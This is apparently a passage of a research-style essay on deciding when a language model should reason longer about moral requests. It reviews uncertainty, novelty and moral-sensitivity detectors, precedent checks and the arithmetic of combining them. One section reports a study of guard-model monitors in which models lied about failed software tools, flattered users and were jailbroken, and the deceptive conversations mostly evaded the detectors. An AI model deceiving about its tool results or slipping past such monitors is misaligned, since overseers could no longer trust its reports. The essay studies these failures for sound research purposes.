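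The second premise is too strong. If consistency were no evidence, entropy couldn't have predicted which verdicts would change. But the evidence can be very weak. Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 out of 1,000 requests are hard, and that a model gives ten matching answers to 95% of the easy requests and 80% of the hard ones. That makes 855 easy requests and 80 hard ones with matching answers, so a request with matching answers has an 8.6% chance of being hard, only slightly below the initial 10%. A request with mixed answers has a 31% chance. Mixed answers are therefore a useful warning, but relying on them would miss 80 of the 100 hard requests.

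The third premise follows from the cost rule. For the feeding tube, longer thought was worthwhile if it had more than a 0.5% chance of correcting a bad answer. If it would do so in one in ten hard cases, the chance after ten matching answers is still about 0.9%, which is above that threshold. For the wedding speech, the chance had to exceed 50%, so a quick answer would be fine whether or not the replies matched. The conclusion therefore holds in a slightly weaker form. Low uncertainty can justify a quick answer when little is at stake, but it does very little to justify one in a serious case.

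### Looking inside the model

Using the model's internal probabilities can improve the signal by showing uncertainty that may not appear in sampled answers. If a model gives the less likely option a 3% probability, ten samples will all match about 74% of the time, but the 3% can be read directly from the probabilities. This measurement is more precise, but training still affects it because training changes those same probabilities.

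Kwon and colleagues tried to restore some doubt by randomly switching off parts of the models' attention as they answered, a technique called dropout. At the higher of two rates, 24 of the 32 models made choices closer to people's. To see where the extra uncertainty came from, the researchers used the relation

I = H(average p) − average H(p)

Suppose a model chooses the first option with a probability of 0.9 in one dilemma and 0.1 in another. The average probability is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. But the entropy within each dilemma is only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits (I) come from the difference between the two dilemmas.

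Dropout raised the total entropy mainly by raising I, meaning that the models' choices varied more from case to case. The average entropy within dilemmas hardly changed, so on average the models were about as uncertain about each case as before. A trigger depends on uncertainty about the individual case, so this experiment offers little help, even though dropout made the models' choices more like people's.

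An activation probe trained on cases where people disagree might do better, because it would learn to recognise contested questions instead of measuring the model's confidence. But it would need the same human data as any other predictor of disagreement.

### Changing the wording

Asking the same question in different ways can expose inconsistency that repeating one wording misses. Suppose a model answers each of two wordings ten times, always advising telling the friend under the first and saying nothing under the second. The entropy is 0 for each wording but 1 bit for all twenty replies together. Scherrer and colleagues pooled answers across their six versions for this reason. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) later found that changing the question type markedly reduced consistency on Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios.

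Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, no more than chance variation would produce, whereas retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Even posts with an entropy of 0.05 had a 15% to 25% chance of a different verdict after an average alteration, so rewording catches uncertain cases that repeated sampling would miss.

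A trigger based on changed verdicts can also catch too many cases. Asking the same models to explain themselves before giving a verdict, rather than after, changed 23% of verdicts on the original posts, so a trigger that responded to every such change would often fire because of format. Other models hardly respond to rewording. Madur included ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, and every model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs.

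For the feeding tube request, a service could restate the case from the father's point of view or the doctor's. If the advice changed, that would be a good reason for the model to think longer. If it didn't, the model might have a sound view or be applying the same rule to every version.

### Asking several models

A model can give the same answer every time even when other models give a different one. The five models Madur tested gave different verdicts on 21 of 100 scenarios, although each model's own verdicts seldom varied. Madur set some models to minimise randomness, so they may look more consistent than they would in ordinary use, but the results still suggest that comparing a model with a second one can reveal disputes that repeated sampling misses.

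On the Reddit posts, pairs of models agreed 71% of the time on average. Disagreement would therefore be a sensitive trigger, but it would use a lot of compute because it would flag a large share of everyday questions and require at least two models to answer each of them.

Models can agree on moral questions that divide people, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. In the 2023 study, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had strongly correlated preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, and all four favoured refusing to help the terminally ill mother die. People seriously disagree about that case, the study's closest to the feeding tube request. Russo and colleagues also tested a panel of models. Where people were evenly divided, the panel's gap was about 0.3, only slightly better than the GPT models' 0.34. Adding more models may not help if they share the same weakness.

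A model's reasoning may also indicate moral difficulty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined traces from three reasoning models for signs that the model had checked or reconsidered its first view. When one model did this on a post, the others did so 85% of the time. Models agreed on only 25% of the posts with a lot of rechecking, compared with 82% of those with little. Rechecking therefore seems to mark disputed cases, but it appears only once a model is reasoning, so a system could use it to extend a reasoning budget but not to decide whether to start reasoning.

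None of these remedies would help with the spreadsheet request, because every model could be rightly confident about the formula without considering the tenants.

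## Novelty as a signal of moral difficulty

A model can be consistent and confident about a request that no settled rule covers, because it has learned a confident answer to something similar. A trigger could detect such requests directly by measuring their novelty. However, existing detectors measure how unusual the text is, so they can miss a plainly worded request that raises a question nobody has settled.

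### Statistical and moral novelty

An input is statistically novel if it is unlike a model's training data, and morally novel if settled rules and precedents fail to cover the case. An input can be novel in either sense without being novel in the other. Greene's advice to reason carefully about unfamiliar problems concerns moral novelty.

| | Settled moral question | Unsettled moral question |
|---|---|---|
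| Common wording | The emergency request | The dead father's voice request |
| Rare wording | A first-aid question in a rare dialect | An engineer pastes raw output from a paralysed woman's brain implant. The software has decoded a refusal of treatment that she never confirmed, and he asks whether her doctors should obey it. |

A detector of statistical novelty would flag the bottom row. It would catch the implant case but miss the dead father's voice, and it would delay the first-aid reply. The model has some reason to be careful with the dialect, which it might misunderstand, but a translation check would address that risk better than moral reasoning would.

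Even a perfect detector of moral novelty would miss the feeding tube request, which is hard but familiar. It would also flag some easy new questions, such as whether delivery robots may push wheelchair users off the pavement.

### How OOD detectors work

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) defines an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the process that produced the training data would generate it with probability below some threshold. Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for ordinary language, so detectors use substitutes.

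Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i before reading it. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Text in a rare dialect has high perplexity because many of its tokens are unexpected, but a single odd detail barely raises it. If 99 tokens out of 100 have a probability of 0.25 and the other has 0.001, the perplexity rises only from 4 to 4.2.

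Other detectors use the model's internal representation of the text, which is a list of numbers, z. The Mahalanobis distance, d, measures how far z is from the average of the training examples, μ (mu):

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ (sigma) records how much each number usually varies and which numbers vary together, so the formula measures distance relative to the usual spread. Suppose two of the numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Being 5 away from the average gives a distance of 5 on the first number but only 0.5 on the second.

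Detectors often average z over all the tokens, which can hide what is unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average about (0, 0), even though their tokens differ. Their method, AP-OOD, learns how much weight to give each token, much as the attention probe for stakes does.

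Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance from a new input to the most similar training examples instead of to their average. This helps when the examples form separate groups. If half of the training examples are recipes and half are legal letters, an input midway between the groups is close to the overall average, so its Mahalanobis distance is small even though it resembles none of the examples.

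### What the detectors catch

Hofmann and colleagues tested how well these methods distinguish BBC articles from four other kinds of text, using a model trained to summarise BBC news. They measured perplexity on the model's summary and the two distances on the input text. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
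| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Articles from 38 other news publications | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Reddit posts | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Casual conversations | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

All three methods did much better when the kind of writing changed than when only the publisher changed. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same weakness in the Mahalanobis distance, which works for inputs that differ greatly from the training data in meaning and style but often fails on inputs close to it in meaning. The request for a message in the dead father's voice is probably of the second kind, since it looks much like any other request to write a message in someone's style.

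AP-OOD did far better than the best earlier method on the news task. With the threshold set so that 95% of BBC articles passed as familiar, the earlier method also let through 28% of the unfamiliar texts on average, while AP-OOD let through 5%. The improvement was much smaller for a model that translated English into French, from 77% to 70%.

In translation, perplexity was competitive with the two distances. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence has few correct translations, so an uncertain model is probably facing something unfamiliar. Summarising is different because an article has many good summaries, and a model can be uncertain about the next word even when the article is familiar. Moral advice is more like summarising in this respect, so the perplexity of a reply may be a poor indicator of whether the question was new.

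In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether novelty detectors can help a guard model, a classifier that checks conversations for unsafe behaviour. They trained guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about a failed software tool. They set every threshold so that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations raised an alarm.

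Adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to one guard model raised the average share of failures it caught from 38.8% to 45.7%. Without the familiar failures included in that average, the share for the seven new kinds rose from 31% to 39%. The largest gain was on jailbreaks, from 46% to 70%. But the combined system caught less than 3% of insecure code and less than 3% of each of the two kinds of deception about tools. Only a few tokens in the deceptive conversations were unusual, so the average perplexity stayed low.

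In one test closely resembling the first-aid question in a rare dialect, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the distance detector's training data lowered the latter rate to 7.6%, and the system still caught as many failures. A developer who notices such false alarms can therefore fix them easily, but the added conversations only train the detector to treat Swahili as normal.

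None of these experiments used moral dilemmas, so they don't show whether a novelty score can identify unsettled moral questions. A direct test could pair requests with equally common wording, where one raises a question that ethicists consider settled and the other raises a question they consider open. If a detector gave the open question the higher score only about half the time, it would be useless as a sign of moral novelty.

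### Unlike which training data?

A developer can't measure how far a request is from a model's training data without knowing what that data was, and for most leading models, only the company that trained them knows. Hofmann and colleagues list this as an obstacle to using their method on large language models. They add that the training data is so broad that it is hard to find anything clearly outside it, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which data should count as familiar.

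Whether the request about the dead father's voice counts as novel depends on which training phase is the standard. The first phase uses an enormous amount of text, which probably includes stories about forged letters and fake séances, so the request would be familiar. It would be novel by the standard of a later phase, which teaches the model how to treat users and might contain no such request. Feng and colleagues use the later phase because they think models learn there what counts as safe. They avoided the problem of secret data by training their own guard models.

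A company could fit a detector to its own later-phase data, but the detector would flag many harmless requests that the data left out. It could also miss morally important differences. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that made no difference in training. For example, if nothing in training depended on whether people had agreed to have their voice imitated, the model could represent a request to write in someone's voice without their consent almost the same way as an ordinary ghostwriting job.

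Even though Hofmann and colleagues knew which texts counted as familiar, their results varied by task. The two distances clearly beat perplexity on news summaries but only roughly matched it in translation. A developer who knows the data would therefore still have to compare the methods for each task.

Statistical novelty also doesn't always lead to mistakes. For example, McKenzie and colleagues' stakes probe still did well on datasets quite unlike its training messages.

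### Familiar dilemmas with a changed detail

Familiar wording can lead a model to answer a different question from the one asked. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and a lever would divert it towards one who is alive. Pulling the lever would kill someone and save nobody, but the wording is nearly the same as in the famous dilemma, in which pulling it saves five lives.

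Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics*, found that models often gave the standard answer to altered versions of familiar dilemmas. In one such dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented. According to Mount Sinai, the hospital system where two of the researchers work, many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

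The researchers also altered a riddle in which a boy is injured in a car accident with his father, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave this answer even when the text stated that the surgeon was the boy's father. The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models, according to a passage from the later journal article reproduced in Mind Matters News' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025).

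Soffer and colleagues report that o1, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, did not consistently avoid these errors. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* found that when OpenAI's o-series models reasoned for longer, they resisted distractions but relied too heavily on how a problem was framed. A model that has mistaken the transfusion case for the original could use the extra reasoning to build a better argument for overriding the parents.

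Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) reports that reasoning models clearly did better than ordinary ones on simple problems unrelated to morality. But the reasoning models' results still varied considerably when the researchers changed details without changing the problems' structure or difficulty.

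The altered transfusion case is also a problem for novelty detectors. It is morally easy, because the parents' consent removes the dilemma, but a model can get it wrong because the case looks so familiar. A few altered words would barely change average perplexity. A detector that flagged the single most surprising token might do better. In the earlier example, the average rose only from 4 to 4.2, but the odd token was 250 times less likely than the others. But names and typing errors are also surprising, so such a detector could raise many false alarms.

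Altered cases also help to show whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A model could answer a famous dilemma correctly either way, but a correct answer to a version with one decisive fact changed is better evidence of reasoning. The name of a dilemma might also prompt a stock answer. For this reason, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), which re-examined an experiment whose prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem," added versions that described the situation instead of naming it.

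### When a rule should give way

A case can fit the wording of a rule even when following the rule would defeat its purpose. Levine and colleagues describe a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". An ordinary car bringing medical staff to the scene may reasonably drive in, while an ambulance whose driver is making a social visit should stay out. They also describe a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If every affected neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, the ban doesn't protect anyone that night, although a police officer who didn't know about the agreement would be right to enforce it.

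*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin et al., 2022) examined how well language models could account for people's judgments about such exceptions. It was published a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its findings are mainly of historical interest.

Levine and colleagues' experiment with 2025 models is closer to a test of moral novelty. They describe their easy cases as within the range of situations the rule was meant to govern, and their hard cases, such as the one about Chloe's email, as outside it. This resembles OOD detection, except that cases are compared with the purpose of a rule rather than with a collection of text. When the prompt let models choose how to reason, they simulated a negotiation more often in the hard cases, so they could at least sometimes detect that a rule didn't fit.

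But the experiment doesn't show that they were responding to novelty, because the prompt also mentioned the stakes, and breaking the rule brought much larger benefits in the hard cases. A clearer test would keep the benefits the same and change only whether the rule still served its purpose. The cases also made clear who would gain and who would lose, which real requests often don't.

### Asking the model for a precedent

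A simpler approach is to have the model name the rule or precedent that seems to cover a request and check whether it applies. If none applies, the model thinks longer. The check takes only a few dozen tokens and, unlike perplexity, addresses the moral question itself. In the case of the dead father's voice, a model might cite the rules about impersonation and then find that they barely cover a family imitating one of its own dead.

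Feng and colleagues tried something similar when they asked a model with 9 billion parameters how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Its answers alone caught only 10.3% of failures, while the guard model caught 38.8%. Together they caught 41.2% and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. The model's estimate therefore added some information without reacting much to the change of language. But the question was about safety, and a larger model might do better.

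One objection is that a model that has matched a request to the wrong precedent will also report that a precedent covers it, so the mistake that produces the bad advice also keeps the model from thinking longer. In the altered transfusion case, the model could correctly state that doctors may sometimes override parents who refuse treatment, then wrongly conclude that this precedent covers the case.

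Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 100 morally novel requests, recognises 60 as new and mistakes the other 40 for familiar cases. It is asked whether a precedent applies to each request, and answering "no" triggers longer thinking. It answers "no" for 55 of the 60 but only 5 of the 40. The trigger therefore catches 60% of the novel requests but misses 35 of the 40 in which the model was about to apply the wrong rule.

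The problem may come from how models learn. Levine and colleagues point out that common training methods somewhat resemble legal precedent, since they show a model cases with judgments attached and train it to give the judgment that fits the closest case. A model trained this way will nearly always find a closest case, even when the match is poor.

It could help if a developer had the model list the facts that a precedent depends on and look for each one in the request, instead of asking whether the precedent applies. The precedent for overriding parents depends on their refusal, which is missing from the altered case. Ghostwriting depends on the consent of the person in whose name the text is written, and the dead father never consented. The model could also look for a precedent that supports the opposite answer, such as a forged letter. If the two precedents conflict and neither fits well,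 the question is probably unsettled.

This check has weaknesses. A model that has misread the transfusion case might report a refusal that isn't there, so it may be safer for a second model to check without seeing the first one's answer. Listing facts also wouldn't catch a case like the emergency vehicles sign, where the facts match but the purpose doesn't, unless the model considers what the rule is for. And a model encouraged to look for exceptions may be easier to talk out of a good rule. That risk is small if an apparent exception only leads to more reasoning, but serious if the model treats it as permission to break the rule.

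The model also has to recognise which facts matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that in new scenarios full of irrelevant detail, several models were worse at this than people.

Checking the conditions of a precedent could also help with hard questions that are familiar. In the feeding tube request, the rule of following a patient's most recent document applies only if the father understood that document. The check would prompt the model to ask the daughter whether he understood it, even though nothing about the request is new.

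## Noticing an unannounced moral problem, and combining the signals

The spreadsheet request is unlikely to trigger any of the signals described so far. Its wording suggests low stakes, most models would write much the same formula every time, and questions about formulas are common. To see the problem, a model has to consider what the column contains and who depends on it. Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, and several recent studies have tried to measure it.

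### Moral features among irrelevant details

In 2025, Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both the models and members of the public read short scenarios, named the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons and reached a conclusion. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people judged pairs of these answers.

The first experiment used 12 published scenarios whose moral features are easy to spot. Four of the six models beat the public at naming those features. GPT-4o did best, with a score implying it would win about 58% of comparisons with a human answer. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Three models did worse than the public on these, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won only about 41% of comparisons. But no model differed significantly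 from the public in its reasons or conclusions, so those three had more trouble noticing the morally relevant features than reasoning about them.

The researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario, and different people wrote them in the two experiments. Better human answers in the second experiment could therefore explain some of the reversal. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which might mean that the judges couldn't recognise expertise.

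Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put an irrelevant story in front of each moral question. The stories were pleasant (one was about a picnic), neutral or unpleasant. After an unpleasant story, Llama-3.2-3B's probability of following a moral rule fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. It fell even in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But when the researchers compared unpleasant stories with neutral ones, the largest drop in any of the four models was only somewhat over 10 points. Much of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from having any story before the question.

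Sauter and Schirmer gave dilemmas added context that does matter morally, by spelling out the benefit of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly or turning a stranger into a relative. In most of the shifts they found, the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The answers of 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios also shifted, by 8 to 12 points, so the models' shifts aren't simply errors. People responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to the stated benefit.

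*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from a test called MORPH-1K. GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 short moral cases. The researchers then added noise, which was either a story from Shaw and colleagues, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier chat. Eight models released in 2026 listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise.

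A program compared the two lists by matching each feature with the closest one in meaning and averaging the similarities. The models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 would mean identical lists. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists' meaning stayed much the same.

But this average can hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case without noise. Nine of them have matches scoring 0.88 in its list for the noisy version, but the best match for the tenth, the only one about the tenants, scores 0.50. The average is (9 × 0.88 + 0.50) / 10, or about 0.84, which is well within the range the researchers count as stable. They also acknowledge that a model could score well by giving generic answers, so stability doesn't show that it found the right features.

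### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the models produced | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | Removed loaded words and added irrelevant details | Features, reasons and a conclusion | Three of six models were worse than people at naming features |
| Shaw and colleagues | Added an irrelevant story | A choice or a verdict | Choices shifted, by over 30 points in one small model |
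| Sauter and Schirmer | Added morally relevant context | A choice | Most shifts were 5 to 15 points |
| Kilov and colleagues, 2026 | Added stories, details or chats | A list of features | The lists stayed similar |

Both studies used the same stories, so the stories can't explain why Shaw and colleagues found large shifts and MORPH-1K found stability. But the models and tasks differed. Three of the four models in Shaw and colleagues' study had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and in the test with the largest shifts, the models had to choose an option within three tokens. The models in MORPH-1K were much more capable and ran at high reasoning effort. A model could also list the same features after an unpleasant story but weigh them differently, and the list wouldn't show that.

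The difference between the two studies by Kilov and colleagues matters more for the spreadsheet request. In their 2025 study, they removed the words that signal a moral problem. In MORPH-1K, they added details but kept the original wording, and they favoured cases whose vocabulary was most clearly moral. One MORPH-1K case describes a family that meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older relatives. The case ends by stating the moral question, and the noisy version adds a ticking clock and a spoon tapping a glass. The clerk never states a moral question, so a model that can ignore details like the clock might still overlook the tenants.

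### Noticing without being asked

In all four studies, the models were told to look for moral features or make a moral judgment. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found the same in nearly all of the 69 earlier evaluations they surveyed for *Beyond Verdicts*. By their count, only one required models to extract the moral details from a raw stream of information. Only three tested whether a model recognises that it needs more information, as it must in the spreadsheet request.

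The closest test of whether models notice a moral problem unprompted is about animals. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models act as travel agents. In one of 13 scenarios, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and doesn't mention animals. The model can search seven options, read about them and buy a ticket. Two options, a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, count as harmful. The other five include a flamenco show and a cathedral tour.

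Choosing at random would avoid harm 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%. The researchers then told the models that they worked for a company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects. The rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, 48 on average. The models evidently had the information to avoid many of the harmful options, but seldom used it unless their instructions made it relevant.

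These results don't prove that the models failed to notice the animals. Brazilek and colleagues made the harmful option the best match for each request, so a model that gave users what they asked for would score below chance. A model could also notice the bull and decide that an adult may choose a legal event. Researchers could separate these explanations by counting how often a model mentions the animals before it books. Brazilek and colleagues did check 3,120 transcripts, but they were looking for signs that the models knew they were being tested, and they found none.

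MANTA is a test that puts animal welfare issues into ordinary questions and measures whether the model raises them unprompted. Similar tests about tenants, patients or employees would be more informative about how models handle most moral requests, since people disagree about how much animals matter.

### The regress argument

There is a general reason to expect triggers to fail on requests like the clerk's.

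1. To flag the right requests, a trigger has to respond to what makes them hard.
2. If the wording doesn't reveal the difficulty, recognising it takes much of the judgment that longer thought was supposed to provide.
3. A cheap trigger lacks that judgment.
4. A cheap trigger will therefore miss requests whose difficulty is hidden, which is where it is most needed because the user may not have noticed the problem either.

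The regress arises because a trigger with better judgment would use more computation, and something would then have to decide which requests justified using it. Kilov and colleagues faced a similar problem in MORPH-1K. They avoided using a language model to grade the others because they would first have had to know that the grader was morally sensitive.

The first premise is too strong. A smoke alarm detects something that usually comes with fire, and a trigger can likewise respond to words such as "eviction" or "life support" without understanding why they matter. This weakens the argument only when a request contains such signs, and the clerk's request contains few.

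The second premise is that recognising a problem is much of the work of solving it. This is false for the feeding tube request, where anyone can see that the father's two documents conflict and the hard part is deciding what to do about it. In the spreadsheet request, the hard part is noticing the problem. Once a model suspects that tenants could lose money they need, it can ask the clerk what the column contains.

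In computer science, checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Snoswell and colleagues use this principle to argue that good moral evaluations could help train better models. But checking requires a proposed solution, and nobody has suggested to the model that the formula might hurt someone. Experiments by Kilov and colleagues in 2025 also suggest that noticing a moral problem can be the harder part, at least for some models.

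### A brief check on every request

A check that runs on every request doesn't need a trigger, so it stops the regress. Before answering, the model could write a sentence or two naming anyone besides the user who might lose something important, and reason further only if it names someone. At $50 per million output tokens, a 50-token check costs a quarter of a cent, or $25 for 10,000 requests. Giving each of those requests 20,000 reasoning tokens would cost $10,000.

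Some evidence suggests that asking directly helps. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) tested models on 100 dilemmas from *MOREBENCH*, the benchmark in which experts wrote the criteria for good moral reasoning. In open-ended answers, three leading models scored 68% to 72% against those criteria, and four small models scored about 54% to 58%. When the models were asked to list what a good analysis should cover, the leading models' lists captured 84% to 89% of the experts' points, and the small models' captured 81% to 86%. A small, cheap model might therefore be able to run the check.

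These results may be too favourable, though. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored higher on the listing task than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either the task was easy or the grading model gave credit for very general points, such as considering everyone affected. Grading each list against the criteria for a different dilemma would show how much credit general points can earn. The study also presented every case as a moral dilemma, so it doesn't show whether the models would notice one among ordinary requests.

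A check could also flag moral problems where there are none. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a set of Reddit comments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 98% of those labelled as moral but also 79% of the others. GPT-4o mini flagged only 34% of the others, but it found just 69% of the moral ones. A check that flagged 79% of ordinary requests would save little computation compared with always thinking longer.

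The wording of the check could matter a lot. Almost any request touches on morality, so a model asked whether a request raises a moral issue is likely to say yes. If asked who could lose something important, it should answer "nobody" for a column of office supplies and "the tenants" for the clerk's column. Asking whether to refuse would probably add less, because models tend to decide that before they start reasoning.

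The check also can't reveal facts the model doesn't have. If the clerk pastes in only two column letters and a condition, the model can at most suspect a problem and ask a question. If the clerk attaches the spreadsheet, the model might find a heading that shows what the payments are for.

For this reason, extending the reasoning midway could help. An AI agent might start with little time to think, open the file, see the heading and then give itself more. But the agent still has to recognise that the heading matters. The travel agents could read a description of the bullfight before buying the ticket, and most still bought tickets for harmful events. A developer could therefore repeat the brief check at fixed points, such as after the agent opens a file and before it does anything that is hard to undo.

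The regress argument implies that a trigger that uses little compute will miss some hidden problems, but it doesn't establish how many. A brief check could catch a useful share of them even if it doesn't match the judgment of a long deliberation.

### The arithmetic of combined detectors

A developer could also run several detectors and think longer whenever any of them raises an alarm. If each of n detectors catches a share t of the hard requests and their misses are independent, together they catch

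1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

If three detectors each catch half of the requests they should flag, and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three miss the same requests, they catch only 50%. Combining detectors also adds false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of the other requests and these errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

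Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that 40% of hard requests are hidden from all three detectors, as the spreadsheet request may be, and that each detector catches five in six of the rest. Each still catches half of all hard requests, but together they catch 0.6 × (1 − (1/6)³), or just under 60%. Adding more detectors of the same kind could never raise the total above 60%.

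The table applies this to 10,000 requests, 100 of them hard. As in the earlier example, a bad answer counts as a loss of 100, and each use of longer thought counts as a loss of 0.5 and corrects any hard case it is used on. The net gain is the loss prevented minus the loss from thinking longer.

| Arrangement | Hard requests caught | False alarms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 50 | 495 | about 4,730 |
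| Three detectors, independent misses | 87.5 | 1,412 | about 8,000 |
| Three detectors, 40 requests hidden from all | about 60 | 1,412 | about 5,240 |
| Three detectors, identical misses | 50 | 1,412 | about 4,270 |
| Longer thought for every request | 100 | 9,900 | 5,000 |

Three detectors are worse than one if they all miss the same requests but raise false alarms independently. If 40 requests are hidden, using the three detectors is only slightly better than thinking longer about every request.

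The developer could instead require alarms from two of the three detectors. If false alarms are independent, they would fall to about 0.7% of ordinary requests. With 40 requests hidden, the system would still catch about 56 of the 100 hard ones, and the net gain would rise to about 5,490. So when the detectors tend to miss the same requests, requiring two of them to agree can be better than acting on every alarm.

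This calculation treats all three detectors as measuring the same thing, but stakes, uncertainty and novelty are different properties, so the detectors might miss different requests. Thinking longer whenever any detector fires would also combine their false alarms. The stakes detector would delay the emergency reply, and the uncertainty detector would trigger unnecessary thought about the wedding speech. Requiring the detectors to agree could miss the feeding tube request, which may look high-stakes but neither uncertain nor new. A developer would do better to train a combined detector on cases where people have judged whether more thought was worthwhile.

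### Do real misses coincide?

Nobody appears to have run stakes, uncertainty and novelty detectors on the same moral requests and counted the ones they all missed, though it would be simple to do. If two detectors each catch half of the hard requests and their misses are independent, 25% of the hard requests should get past both. In the example with hidden requests, about 42% do.

Gao's medical reports provide some indirect evidence that a words-only detector and an activation probe often miss different reports. His words-only detector caught 38% of the high-stakes reports, and his probe caught 50%. If their misses were independent, at least one of them would catch 1 − 0.62 × 0.50, or 69%. His combined detector came close to that, at 64%, but it had its own threshold and didn't simply flag every report that either one flagged.

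Feng and colleagues' results suggest more overlap, because their guard model still missed nearly all of the insecure code after they added two novelty signals. All the detectors treated that code as ordinary, and they would probably treat the clerk's formula the same way. For the same reason, McKenzie and colleagues' two-stage design can help only with requests that at least one stage can detect.

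Using several models as detectors may not solve the problem either. In the travel study, the ten models came from five developers but tended to fail on the same scenarios. On average, they avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a camel ride in Morocco only 2% of the time and a marine park in Orlando only 1%. In the Morocco and Orlando scenarios, a second model would therefore rarely have corrected the first.

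Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from the models' training data. Models did better on activities for which a larger share of public discussion concerned animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). The result is tentative, since there were only 13 scenarios and the researchers couldn't inspect the training data. But if they are right, models will tend to overlook harms that people seldom write about, such as a spreadsheet formula that stops hardship payments.

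### A decisive test

A good test would start with a random sample of real requests, used with permission and including any earlier messages and attached files. Kilov and colleagues explain that researchers usually make moral scenarios easier to recognise by leaving out irrelevant details, using words such as "steal" and ending with an explicit choice. A sample of real requests would avoid this, and many of the requests would involve no moral problem.

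The researchers would keep borderline cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that unstable verdicts were concentrated in cases where the model was already close to changing its answer, so longer thought is most likely to affect the outcome there.

Experts would label each request by whether it needs deliberation, not by whether it is about ethics. They would see all the relevant context, including what the clerk's column contains. They would then judge how much harm a bad answer could do and whether a careful adviser would stop to think. The experts should include people who know the work, such as housing officers and nurses, as well as philosophers. The researchers would record disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. They would also note whether the model could have discovered the problem or could only have asked about it, so that they don't count it as a trigger's failure when the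 trigger had no access to the relevant fact.

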